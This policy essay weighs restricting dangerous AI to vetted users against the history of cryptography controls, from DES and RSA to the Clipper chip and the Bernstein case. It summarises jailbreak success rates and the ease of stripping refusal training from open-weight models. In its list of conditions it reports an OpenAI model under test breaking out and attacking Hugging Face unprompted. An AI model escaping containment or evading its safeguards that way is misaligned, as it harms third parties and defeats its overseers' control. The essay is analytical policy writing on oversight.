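# Restricting Dangerous AI to Trusted Users, and the Comparison with Cryptography

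## The claim and what it requires

Vetted access is the practice of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system's more dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Supporters hold that an AI able to help cause a plague or carry out a computer attack can still do good work for scientists and defenders if nobody else can use it. Critics point to the history of cryptography, the craft of scrambling messages so that only the holder of a key can read them. Governments tried for decades to keep the best cryptography to themselves, but it spread anyway. AI companies already run vetted-access programmes, and in June 2026 the United States government issued a directive against one company's newest model three days after its launch. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, describes how the question of who may use such models is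 moving out of open politics.

### The argument for trusted hands

In its simplest form, the argument is that if misuse is the danger, only people who will not misuse the capability should have it. Nottingham (2026) generalizes this in *The Good-Faith Actor Principle*. She argues that the most advanced technologies should be safe when people who mean well use them, but "don't have to be safe when wielded by people setting out to cause harm". She notes that societies already treat nuclear and biological technology this way. Her aim is less to protect people than to have AI make health and material goods available to everyone. She points out that faster research and manufacturing do not require public access to the strongest systems, since government agencies, scientific projects and the AI companies themselves could do the work.

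Nottingham sorts access into three levels. Universal technologies are available to anyone, Restricted ones to a selected group, and Controlled ones to a still smaller group. She classed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the chatbot models then on sale, as Universal. Companies often widen access to a new model level by level as they test it. For the strongest systems, she would not widen access beyond Restricted.

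She answers three objections. The first is that bad actors will get hold of the system anyway, and she replies only that she is "cautiously optimistic" about securing it. The second is that progress needs the ingenuity of the whole society, and she replies that a Restricted circle can be wide enough to capture most of it. The third is that making an AI safe in bad hands also makes it safer in good ones. She doubts this, because the training that suppresses bad behaviour can also suppress useful variety and make a model brittle, so a system built for trusted users might be a better tool. This last reply is the most original part of her case. Her reply on security is the weakest part and the most vulnerable to the comparison with cryptography.

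*The Good-Faith Actor Principle* still requires an AI that works reliably for well-intentioned people. Nottingham does not claim that vetting users makes the AI reliable, though people who make looser versions of the argument often end up claiming this.

### The fear behind it

Most people who argue for restriction start from a fear of what small groups could do. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. An AI that could coach an average person through the work over weeks or months would give the ability to people who have only the motive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the likelihood of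 success in several relevant areas.

The standard example of a group with the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose founder, Shoko Asahara, prophesied an apocalypse. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, he set about hastening it after the cult's humiliation in the 1990 parliamentary elections. On 20 March 1995, five members boarded trains on three Tokyo subway lines and punctured bags of sarin, a nerve agent. Thirteen people died. ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* adds a fourteenth, who died in 2020, and puts the number of people sickened above 6,000. *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, from Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, gives a figure of 5,800 injured, but counts only victims who received benefit payments.

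Aum had hoped to do much more harm. It had some 10,000 members in Japan and millions of dollars to spend, and it tried biological weapons before focusing on sarin. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) draws on interviews with senior members, some on death row. According to Bleek, it estimates that the cult brewed 450 metric tons of liquid meant to contain botulinum toxin. The liquid poisoned nobody, including a member who reportedly slipped into a tank of it, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of illness. The cult's anthrax was a vaccine strain. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack*, a medical paper on a different cult, puts the number of Aum's failed biological attempts at ten.

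CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports how Danzig explained the contrast at the study's launch. A trained person can make a chemical weapon by following the recipe, he said, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". Amodei thinks an AI tutor could supply that feel. The Aum case does not prove him right. Bleek judges that Aum had so many ways to fail that overcoming one obstacle would only have brought it to the next, and spreading the material was a separate obstacle. Amodei concedes that most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, but he answers that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once".

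Aum is also a hard case for sorting users by their credentials. Asahara's closest aides included doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's top universities, and the head of the biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. When neighbours complained in 1993 of a stench from the cult's Tokyo headquarters, the authorities already suspected Aum of abductions. But they had no strong evidence and had not restricted its activities, according to *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*.

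### Hosted models, open weights and jailbreaks

Whether anyone can keep such a group away from an AI depends on where the AI runs. A model consists of weights, a huge set of numbers that training adjusts until the model gives the desired results. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, puts the cost of initial training at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs far less, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can do it.

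The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests over a network. The provider can therefore see who is asking for what, and can refuse or cut off anyone. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and alter. The definitions in *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, make clear that nobody can recall it.

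Without safeguards, a capable model will try to answer a dangerous question much as it answers a harmless one. Providers therefore train models to refuse certain requests, and many also run a classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Amodei writes that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some Anthropic models.

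A jailbreak is a way to get past a model's safeguards by prompting it. Amodei says that "all models can be jailbroken", which is why Anthropic added classifiers as a second line of defence. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when given ten attempts.

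Open weights are easier for an attacker to misuse because the model can be run without the classifier. Rescorla also reports that undoing a model's training to refuse is fairly easy and reduces its ability only slightly. Vetted access is therefore a policy for hosted models, or for weights that a few holders keep secret. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes such a system. ("Dual-use" describes anything that serves both protection and attack, or both civil and military ends.) Classifiers would assign each answer to a risk category, such as advanced virology, and the system would release the answer only to a user whose verified credentials matched that category. The proposal is conceptual and leaves open how to verify the credentials.

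### Six conditions

For vetted access to make a dangerous AI safe, six things have to be true.

1. Someone can tell good users from bad. This fails when a virologist with a clean record and a secret loyalty to a doomsday cult applies for access and gets it.
2. The provider can keep everyone else out. This fails when a stranger finds a jailbreak or steals the weights.
3. Nobody else supplies the same capability. This fails when a rival company publishes an equally strong open-weight model a few months later.
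4. The AI does what its users intend. This failed in 2026 when an OpenAI model under test broke out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without instruction, as Leicht, in *Locked Down*, relates.
5. Those who hold or grant access do not abuse it. This failed in 2001 when a US biodefence researcher posted anthrax stolen from his own laboratory to politicians, the finding that *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports.
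6. The harm prevented exceeds the harm to those shut out. This fails when a hospital without access overlooks a flaw that the restricted model would have found, and criminals with another tool find it first.

Conditions 1 and 5 are easy to confuse. Condition 1 concerns how applicants are checked, while condition 5 concerns what people do once they have access, including people who were honest when they applied. Condition 5 also covers the companies and governments that decide who may use a powerful AI, since that role gives them a good deal of power. Leicht expects governments to tighten their control and thinks this power is the main danger of their doing so.

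Condition 4 does not depend on anyone's intentions. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind, divide the risks of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment (roughly, an AI pursuing goals its makers did not want), mistakes and structural risks. Restricting access is part of their strategy against misuse. Rescorla similarly distinguishes security problems, which involve a malicious person, from safety problems, in which the system misbehaves even though nobody is malicious. Perfect vetting would remove malicious users but would not reduce the safety problems.

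Condition 6 matters most in computer security, where attackers and defenders want the same tool. A Royal Australian Air Force briefing notes the concern that inconsistent access controls could keep the United States and its allies from strengthening their defences before adversaries catch up.

### What "safe" can mean

How strictly the six conditions must hold depends on what "safe" promises. It can mean preventing misuse for ever, delaying it, or reducing it.

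Permanent prevention is the hardest promise to keep, since one successful outsider or one equal rival breaks it. Anyone who makes it has to show that neither will ever emerge, and past success is weak evidence of that. Rescorla thinks it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users at all, because they can turn to open models, which nobody can "unrelease" once they are in circulation. Leicht thinks a lasting lockdown is possible, because a government that controlled chips and software could use the best AI to watch for competitors and stay ahead of them. No government has tried this yet, so his view rests on an argument about power rather than on past results.

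Delay requires much less, because Condition 3 need only hold for a while. The relevant measure is lead time, the period between a restricted model first having a capability and an unrestricted model matching it. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. Rescorla gives a historical lag of about six months to a year for the best Chinese models, most of them open-weight, and adds that the newest have come closer on some tasks. The value of a delay depends on what defenders do with it. They can repair a lot of software in a few months, but the same time probably helps less in biology. Amodei argues that attackers now have the advantage there, because pathogens spread by themselves while vaccines and treatments have to be organised for large numbers of people. He allows that better technology could one day shift the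 balance.

Showing a reduction requires comparing misuse with and without the restriction. Counting blocked requests is not enough, because some of the people blocked will have gone elsewhere. Rescorla allows that safeguards on hosted models are "modestly effective". He expects well-funded attackers to switch to open models, for which they must find their own computing power and accept slightly weaker results. Safeguards that have this effect still count as reducing misuse, though only slightly.

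The chance of at least one catastrophe accumulates over the years, so a constant reduction in the yearly risk only delays a catastrophe unless defences improve in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people have both the motive and the ability to cause one, and that each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If restriction cuts the 1,000 people to 100, the yearly chance drops to about 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years is still about 63%.

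### The objection from cryptography

Governments once reserved strong ciphers for trusted hands. The ciphers spread anyway. Most people now think that this was good.

The history behind those three sentences centres on the "crypto wars". A keynote from Signal, the maker of an encrypted messaging app, defines these as the American legal and political fights of the 1990s over who could develop and use strong encryption and whether the state should have access to what it protected. For decades before that, the government had an effective monopoly on strong encryption. Writers on AI now readily draw the parallel. Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back* says "We already ran this experiment", though it is a software vendor's blog post and so more an example of the argument than evidence for it.

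The objection contains two claims, and people who make it often switch between them without noticing. The first, that restriction will fail, is a forecast, and it bears on conditions 2 and 3. *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, published by ISACA, an association of information-systems professionals, says the parallel with cryptography suggests that the present controls on AI will not last long. Leicht agrees that the crypto wars are perhaps the clearest case of a modern state failing to restrict a technology. He attributes the failure to the technology itself, which he says was too hard for anyone to control. He thinks AI is easier to control because it depends on large central infrastructure and enormous investment.

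"Restriction would be wrong even if it worked" is a judgement of value, and it bears on conditions 5 and 6. In the case of ciphers, it has support even from a speaker who doubted how much the crypto wars had won. In a talk quoted by the cr.yp.to blog (2024), the speaker granted that the liberalisation of 1999 was a win "in a narrow sense", and said that without it strong ciphers would have missed the benefit of "many eyes and open scrutiny".

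Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A chemist may expect the recipe for a nerve agent to leak and wish that it wouldn't. A civil libertarian may believe that a government could keep the best AI to itself for decades, and dread that outcome. The two claims also need separate evidence. The fact that ciphers spread doesn't show that this was good, and we can't infer from their benefits whether restrictions on AI would work.

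*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a 2026 letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, objects to the power that Anthropic and the US government had just shown over other people's use of AI. It adds that the episode was speeding up efforts by businesses and states to obtain AI that nobody else can switch off. If so, resentment of the restrictions is helping to create the rival supply that condition 3 rules out.

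## Cryptography becomes public knowledge, 1945 to 1991

In 1945 strong cryptography belonged to governments, but by 1991 anyone with a personal computer could get it for free. This happened mostly because people outside government worked out the methods themselves, often with government funding, and leaks played almost no part.

### Ciphers and keys

A cipher is a rule for turning a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, and back. The rule uses a key, a piece of secret information that selects one scrambling from many. In the cipher traditionally attributed to Julius Caesar, the rule is to shift every letter along the alphabet, and the key is the number of places. With a key of 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. An eavesdropper who knows the rule has only 25 keys to try.

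Designers assume that an eavesdropper knows the encryption method. Diffie and Hellman (1976) explain in *New Directions in Cryptography* that an opponent can learn the method by studying a device, and that many commercial users need a public standard anyway. Security therefore has to depend on keeping the key secret. Modern keys are strings of bits (zeros and ones), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 56-bit key thus takes about 65,000 times as much work to find by trial as a 40-bit key. So a government can publish a cipher and still use it to keep its own messages secret, but it cannot stop others from using the cipher to hide their messages from it.

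### How the United States kept cryptography to itself

After the Second World War nearly all buyers of cryptography were governments and their armed forces. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, compare its position to that of nuclear energy. The United States put cryptography for any purpose on the Munitions List, the list of military goods that nobody may export without permission. Each sale needed its own licence, which named the final customer and could take months to obtain. Officials asked whether a sale was militarily unwise, but the law made no allowance for whether the buyer could get the same capability elsewhere (condition 3).

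The export rules also covered technical data. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), officials could treat a talk at a scientific meeting in the United States as an export if foreigners were able to hear it. The government kept its own methods secret by classifying them, and a 1951 law let the Patent Office bar inventors from disclosing theirs.

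But the law mattered less than the shortage of people who understood cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had a near-monopoly on expertise from the early 1950s until about 1970. A few companies, many of them Swiss, sold cipher machines, mainly to governments that could not make their own.

The NSA had serious reasons for wanting cryptographic research to remain secret. According to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, open research might give foreign governments ciphers that the NSA could not break, alert them to weaknesses in their existing ones, or expose something about American codes. A single published discovery could also shorten the life of cipher equipment, which stayed in service for decades. Some machines then in use dated from soon after the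 war, and the NSA was designing new ones to last through 2030. But Wallerstein adds that too much secrecy would leave American business unprotected as it came to depend on electronic communications that criminals or foreign agents could tamper with.

### The Data Encryption Standard and its 56-bit key

Banks were among the first to want that protection. In 1971 Lloyd's Bank asked IBM how to secure its cash dispensers, and IBM had a cipher designed by its researcher Horst Feistel. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal agency, also wanted a cipher, for unclassified government data. The Senate Intelligence Committee later recounted that the Bureau asked the public for proposals in May 1973, received few, and asked again in August 1974. IBM submitted a modified version of Feistel's design, and the Bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it. The result became the Data Encryption Standard (DES)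 in 1977.

IBM's original version of DES had a 128-bit key, but the final standard used 56 bits. Drawing on a declassified NSA history, Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports in Stanford University's magazine that the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, or about 72 quadrillion, which is 256 times as many as a 48-bit key and 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key.

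Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director in 1977, said publicly in 1979 that the charge of tampering with DES to weaken it was "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs calls his statements misleading, if not incorrect. Inman has since described the aim as a cipher that would protect people and companies against everyone except a country with a dedicated codebreaking effort. Security limited in this way weakens every year, because computers get faster and the key stays the same length.

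Martin Hellman of Stanford and his student Whitfield Diffie campaigned for a longer key. Academic critics estimated that breaking DES would cost an attacker roughly $9 million, which a government could easily afford. At a National Bureau of Standards workshop on the mathematics of DES, some participants also thought the 56-bit key was too short.

DES seems not to have had the hidden trapdoor that many critics suspected would let the NSA read everything. The National Research Council found that some of the NSA's changes had apparently strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack few outsiders then knew about. In Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011), a member of one of the teams that had evaluated DES in the 1970s likewise denied that it had a backdoor. He also claimed that the agency wanted the algorithm to be as strong as possible, which is hard to reconcile with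 its request for a 48-bit key. The NSA can have both shortened the key and improved the rest of the design.

The evaluators had not expected DES to last, so nobody had provided a way to lengthen its key. By 1986 the NSA, which had helped to publish DES, had certified more than 400 products that used it. The agency then announced that it would stop endorsing DES after 1988 and offer classified hardware instead. Banks had built their systems around DES and worried about the cost of switching, and the standards bureau renewed it in 1988. Despite the NSA's attempt to replace it, DES stayed in wide use until codebreakers outside government broke it in the late 1990s.

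### Public keys and RSA

DES did not solve the older problem of distributing keys. Two people who want to use an ordinary cipher must first share a key, which somebody has to carry to them. Strangers doing business cannot wait for a courier. Diffie and Hellman also pointed out that a network of *n* users contains (*n*² − *n*)/2 pairs who might want to talk privately, so 1,000 users would need 499,500 keys.

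Diffie and Hellman proposed giving each user two keys: an enciphering key, listed in a public directory, and a deciphering key, kept secret. Anyone could encipher a message to a user, but only that user could decipher it. The scheme works if nobody can calculate the private key from the public one in a feasible time. They also described how two strangers could agree on a secret key over an open line, and how a similar arrangement could produce a digital signature. They did not have a complete two-key system, and wrote that the problem was "still largely open".

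In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) closed this gap with the method now known by their initials, RSA. A simplified version with small numbers can be worked out by hand.

1. Choose two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and multiply them to get *n* = 33.
2. Subtract 1 from each prime and multiply the results: 2 × 10 = 20.
3. Choose a public exponent that shares no factor with 20. Here it is 3.
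4. Find a private exponent that, multiplied by 3, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 20. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21.

The owner publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To send the message 4, a stranger computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The owner computes 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, the original message.

An eavesdropper who sees 33, 3 and 31 can break this version at once by noticing that 33 is 3 × 11 and repeating steps 2 to 4. A computer can easily multiply two primes of a hundred digits each, but in 1977 nobody had published a practical way to work back from the product to the primes. The method's security depends on this difference between multiplying and factoring. To write a full-size version, a programmer needs a way to find large primes and a routine for handling long numbers, but no special materials or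 machinery.

Knowledge of how to build strong cryptography spread much faster than the skill to use it well. Hellman told Corrigan-Gibbs that people still choose bad keys and make other mistakes that let an intelligence agency in.

*Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, and the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent MIT a stamped envelope. They received 7,000 requests. The National Science Foundation, a federal agency that pays for research, had funded the work, and the NSA had reviewed and approved Rivest's grant proposal. The NSA's historian complained that the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Someone reviewing a proposal has little chance of spotting a discovery that the applicant has not yet made.

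### The attempts to restrain researchers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which published Hellman's work and had a symposium coming up at Cornell University. He warned that publishing on encryption could break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Inman denied that the agency was behind the letter, and a Senate committee concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

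Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go ahead. Hellman conceded in his memo that tight control of cryptography had served the Allies well in the war, but he argued that weak commercial cryptography had since become a security threat itself. He had tried earlier to avoid interfering with the NSA's work, but its staff would not tell him which topics to avoid. Secrecy made even voluntary restraint difficult, since a list of forbidden topics would itself have revealed sensitive information.

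Schwartz thought publication was legal. He added that Stanford would defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail for him. He also advised against letting the graduate students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig present their own papers, because the university would find it harder to justify paying their legal bills. Hellman presented the work on 10 October 1977 while the two students stood beside him on the stage, and the government took no action.

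The Patent Office had stronger legal grounds, but it also backed down. In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later, the office told Davida that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. Officials did not explain the order or say when it would end. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, the government lifted the order on Davida in June 1978 and the one on the scrambler that October.

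Inman tried legislation next. His lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could withhold sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, but Congress never seriously considered it. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund Adleman's research in place of the National Science Foundation. Adleman feared that his results would be classified, and the Foundation gave him the grant itself.

This left persuasion as the remaining option. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group that included the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because members without security clearances could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes, which authors could refuse to make. Davida was the only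 member to vote against the proposal, because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, and that the parties resolved both cases. Inman recalled that the system ran for a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. In 1996, however, the National Research Council described it as still running, with only a few requests for changes and no lasting chill on research. Diffie and Landau call the wider attempt to control cryptographic research "a dramatic failure". The review did little harm largely because it had little power over research. The NSA worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

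Conditions for such a review were nearly ideal. Wallerstein counts only a few dozen researchers in the field, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency also understood the mathematics better than almost anyone. Wallerstein doubts that other sciences could adopt the arrangement.

Inman later judged that the harm the NSA had feared was smaller than he had expected, because for years few people outside governments wanted encryption. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that he would now ask how quickly researchers could get strong systems into use, and he pointed to the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter jet as an example of the harm from weak ones. His testimony is strong evidence on condition 6, the balance of harms, because he had led the effort to restrict cryptography. Hellman also has regrets. He thinks he was right about cryptography but that in the heat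 of the dispute he followed his ego instead of asking what was right.

### GCHQ's secret discovery

None of the academics knew that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, already had public-key cryptography. James Ellis of GCHQ showed in a classified report of January 1970 that it was possible, though his scheme was impractical. Schneier writes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that in 1973 Clifford Cocks wrote down what was essentially RSA, and that in 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a method very similar to Diffie and Hellman's key exchange. GCHQ kept all of it secret until December 1997. Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

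Ellis defends GCHQ's secrecy in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*. He writes that most scientists want to publish first, but that cryptography is most valuable when adversaries know least about it. GCHQ kept outsiders away from its papers for 27 years, so condition 2, keeping everyone else out, held throughout. Condition 3 still failed, because researchers outside the agency made the same discoveries. Diffie and Hellman published the idea six years after Ellis's report, and RSA came four years after Cocks's work. Merkle had meanwhile found a partial solution independently, by a different route.

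A government that restricts an idea therefore gains a lead of unknown length, because even if it guards its own files perfectly, it has no way to learn how close outsiders are to the same idea. The lead will probably be short when many people have the same practical problem and need only pencil and paper to work on it, as they did here. The lead is also worth little if the government does not use it. As late as 1981, specialists inside the NSA doubted that public-key cryptography was the future of the field, because the keys were long and the procedures clumsy. People outside the agency, who had networks of strangers to connect, saw the use for it much sooner.

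One case cannot show that outsiders eventually rediscover every secret method. The public learns of secret discoveries mainly when someone else makes them or the holder discloses them, so a method that only GCHQ has found and has kept secret would not appear in any published history. The NSA's early knowledge of differential cryptanalysis suggests that an agency can stay ahead of outside researchers for years in a specialized area.

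### Pretty Good Privacy

Until 1991 most people who knew about public-key cryptography had no convenient way to use it. That year Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Diffie and Landau note that he had no previous experience in cryptography. PGP combined several well-known techniques and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury later investigated Zimmermann for this but brought no charges.

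The export system had developed around companies that shipped machines to named customers and needed the government's goodwill for the next licence. Zimmermann gave his program away over the internet, so he had no list of customers to submit, and every user could make a perfect copy for someone else.

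## Export limits and key escrow, 1991 to 2000

The American government had lost control of cryptographic research by 1991, but officials still decided what American companies could sell abroad. Diffie and Landau argue that officials came to use this power at least as much for its effect at home as for its effect on foreigners. Congress had never restricted the use of ciphers inside the United States, and nobody seriously tried to persuade it to. For most of the 1990s, the export rules had much of the effect that such a law would have had.

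### Licences and the 40-bit limit

An American company could sell any cipher at home but needed a State Department licence for each sale abroad. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T's Bell Laboratories when these events began, points out in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the same laws covered rocket launchers. *Export controls*, an MIT lecture slide from the period, lists posting material on the internet as illegal if people outside the country could reach it.

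Software companies could rarely name the final customer on a licence, because they sold through shops and resellers. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software, agreed on fast approval for products that used one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. Both ciphers were RSA Data Security's trade secrets.

A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could crack a 40-bit message by the crudest methods in about a month. A month of secrecy is of little use for a product plan and even less for a personnel file. The 56-bit key of DES has 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as many possible values, so trying them all at the same speed would have taken nearly 5,500 years.

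The limit did not suit the NSA very well either. Its intercept equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second. While few people encrypted, the agency could treat encryption as a sign that a message was interesting, record it and work on it later. If even a few percent of the world's traffic had used 40-bit keys, this sorting would have become very hard. The agency therefore depended more on most people not using encryption than on the weakness of the permitted ciphers.

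Browser makers dealt with the limit by producing two editions. Americans could get a Netscape browser with 128-bit keys, while the edition for everyone else used 40-bit keys. A browser also needs a public-key method to agree on a key with each website, and the export editions used RSA with 512-bit numbers. RSA key sizes can't be compared directly with 40 or 56 bits, because an attacker factors a number instead of trying keys one by one. Diffie and Landau equate an ordinary key of 64 bits with a public key of about 650, so 512-bit RSA was weak too. According to the cr.yp.to blog's *The sins of the 90s* (2024), 512-bit RSA was the limit for 95% of secure web connections in the late 1990s. That share probably included many Americans, since the weaker end limits the strength of a connection.

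Most companies had good reasons not to make separate editions for home and export. The typical American computer firm earned more than half its revenue abroad, the two editions had to work together, and foreign customers would know they were getting the weaker one. Many firms therefore sold everyone the version they could export.

Officials made exceptions for customers they trusted. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* records that the State Department allowed exports of some DES software to financial institutions and to foreign subsidiaries under American control. In 1997 the government began to approve keys of any length in products built for financial transactions. In 1998 it extended this treatment to insurers, health organisations and, with some limits, online merchants. This was vetted access by category of customer, which is much easier to check than a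 person's intentions (condition 1). But a hospital or a shop could show a need as legitimate as a bank's, and the list of eligible categories kept growing.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. The government worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. AT&T agreed to build it into the product and recalled the DES version. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each.

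The White House announced the Clipper chip on 16 April 1993. The chip used Skipjack, a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, and companies would be able to export it freely. The scheme depended on key escrow, in which somebody holds copies of encryption keys for the authorities to use when the law allows. Blaze describes how the system was meant to work.

1. Every chip has a serial number and its own permanent secret key, the unit key. The government splits the unit key into two shares and deposits them with two separate agencies.
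2. When two people start a secure call, their devices agree on a fresh session key for that call.
3. The chip encrypts a copy of the session key with its unit key. It adds the serial number and a checksum, a short number used to detect errors and tampering, and encrypts the whole package with a "family key" that all the chips share. The result is the Law Enforcement Access Field.
4. The chip sends this field along with the conversation. The chip at the other end refuses to decrypt anything until it has received a field that passes its checks.
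5. Agents with a warrant record the call and the field. They remove the outer layer with the family key and read the serial number.
6. They give the serial number to the two agencies, and each returns its share. The shares together make the unit key, which unlocks the session key, which unlocks the call.

The agents join the two shares using exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. For example, the shares 1010 and 0110 give 1100. Someone who has only the first share learns nothing about the result, because the missing share could combine with it to give any four-bit string. A corrupt official in one agency could therefore do no harm alone, which met part of condition 5, that those who control access do not abuse it. But the unit key never changed, so agents who had obtained it for one call were technically able to read every other call from that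 chip. The two agencies' databases would also have been an attractive target for spies.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, asked for public comments on the scheme. Almost all the written comments opposed it, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). NIST adopted it anyway in February 1994 as a voluntary standard.

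Blaze was sceptical, but the NSA gave him a related device to experiment with and agreed that he could publish what he learned. In 1994 he found that the checks on the access field were so weak that a user could use the strong cipher and still prevent the government from reading the traffic. The *New York Times* reported this on its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic aim of providing very secure communications that remained open to lawful wiretaps. That was a fair reply for users who left the device alone, but the people police most wanted to wiretap had the most reason to tamper with it.

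Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even with a perfect access field, and he does not claim to have caused its failure. Criminals had little reason to choose a system that the government had announced it could read, and honest buyers had to trust a cipher that outsiders could not examine. Clipper also needed a special chip when software was making encryption almost free. No company except AT&T released a full product.

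The government tried again with schemes it called "key recovery", because "escrow" now had a bad reputation. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997) examined the technical risks and costs of these schemes in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. The eleven signatories included Blaze, Diffie and Rivest. By then the plan was also hurting American sales. A committee advising the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that foreign governments and competitors were telling customers that all American encryption products had a back door.

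### Printed code and the courts

The federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann over PGP for more than a year, then dropped the case without giving a reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that a book contributed to the decision. MIT Press had published PGP's source code in a typeface that was easy to scan back into a computer file. Exporting the file required a licence, but the government did not try to stop the book. Officials never claimed that printed code fell outside the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

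This left a rule that was hard to defend, and three men challenged it in court.

The State Department allowed Philip Karn to export a book of encryption source code but not a diskette containing the same code. In 1996 a federal district court in Washington held that it could not review the department's decision to treat the diskette as a defence article. It also dismissed Karn's free-speech claim, reasoning that the government was restricting what the diskette could do for foreign intelligence services, not the ideas on it. Karn argued that the ciphers were already widely available abroad. The judge called this a foreign-policy dispute, "not one into which this Court can or will delve", so the court never tested condition 3. After the Commerce Department also refused Karn a licence, the district court ordered a hearing on whether the diskette was materially different from the printed code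 for someone who wanted a working cipher, a question it had left open.

Daniel Bernstein, who writes the cr.yp.to blog, had written an encryption program called Snuffle as a student and wanted to post it online. He sued in 1995. A district court in California held that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning they required people to get official permission before speaking. The court later ruled the same way on the Commerce Department's rules. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the judge barred enforcement against Bernstein and other users of his program in August 1997, then suspended her order two weeks later while the government appealed.

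On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. It held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. Judge Betty Fletcher compared such code to a mathematician's equations, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. The panel objected that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and allowed no appeal to a judge, but it left open whether the government could license code under other rules. The dissenting judge thought that source code was mainly a tool, since most people use it to protect messages and hardly anyone uses it to express ideas. According to Internet Library, one judge in the majority saw merit in the dissent.

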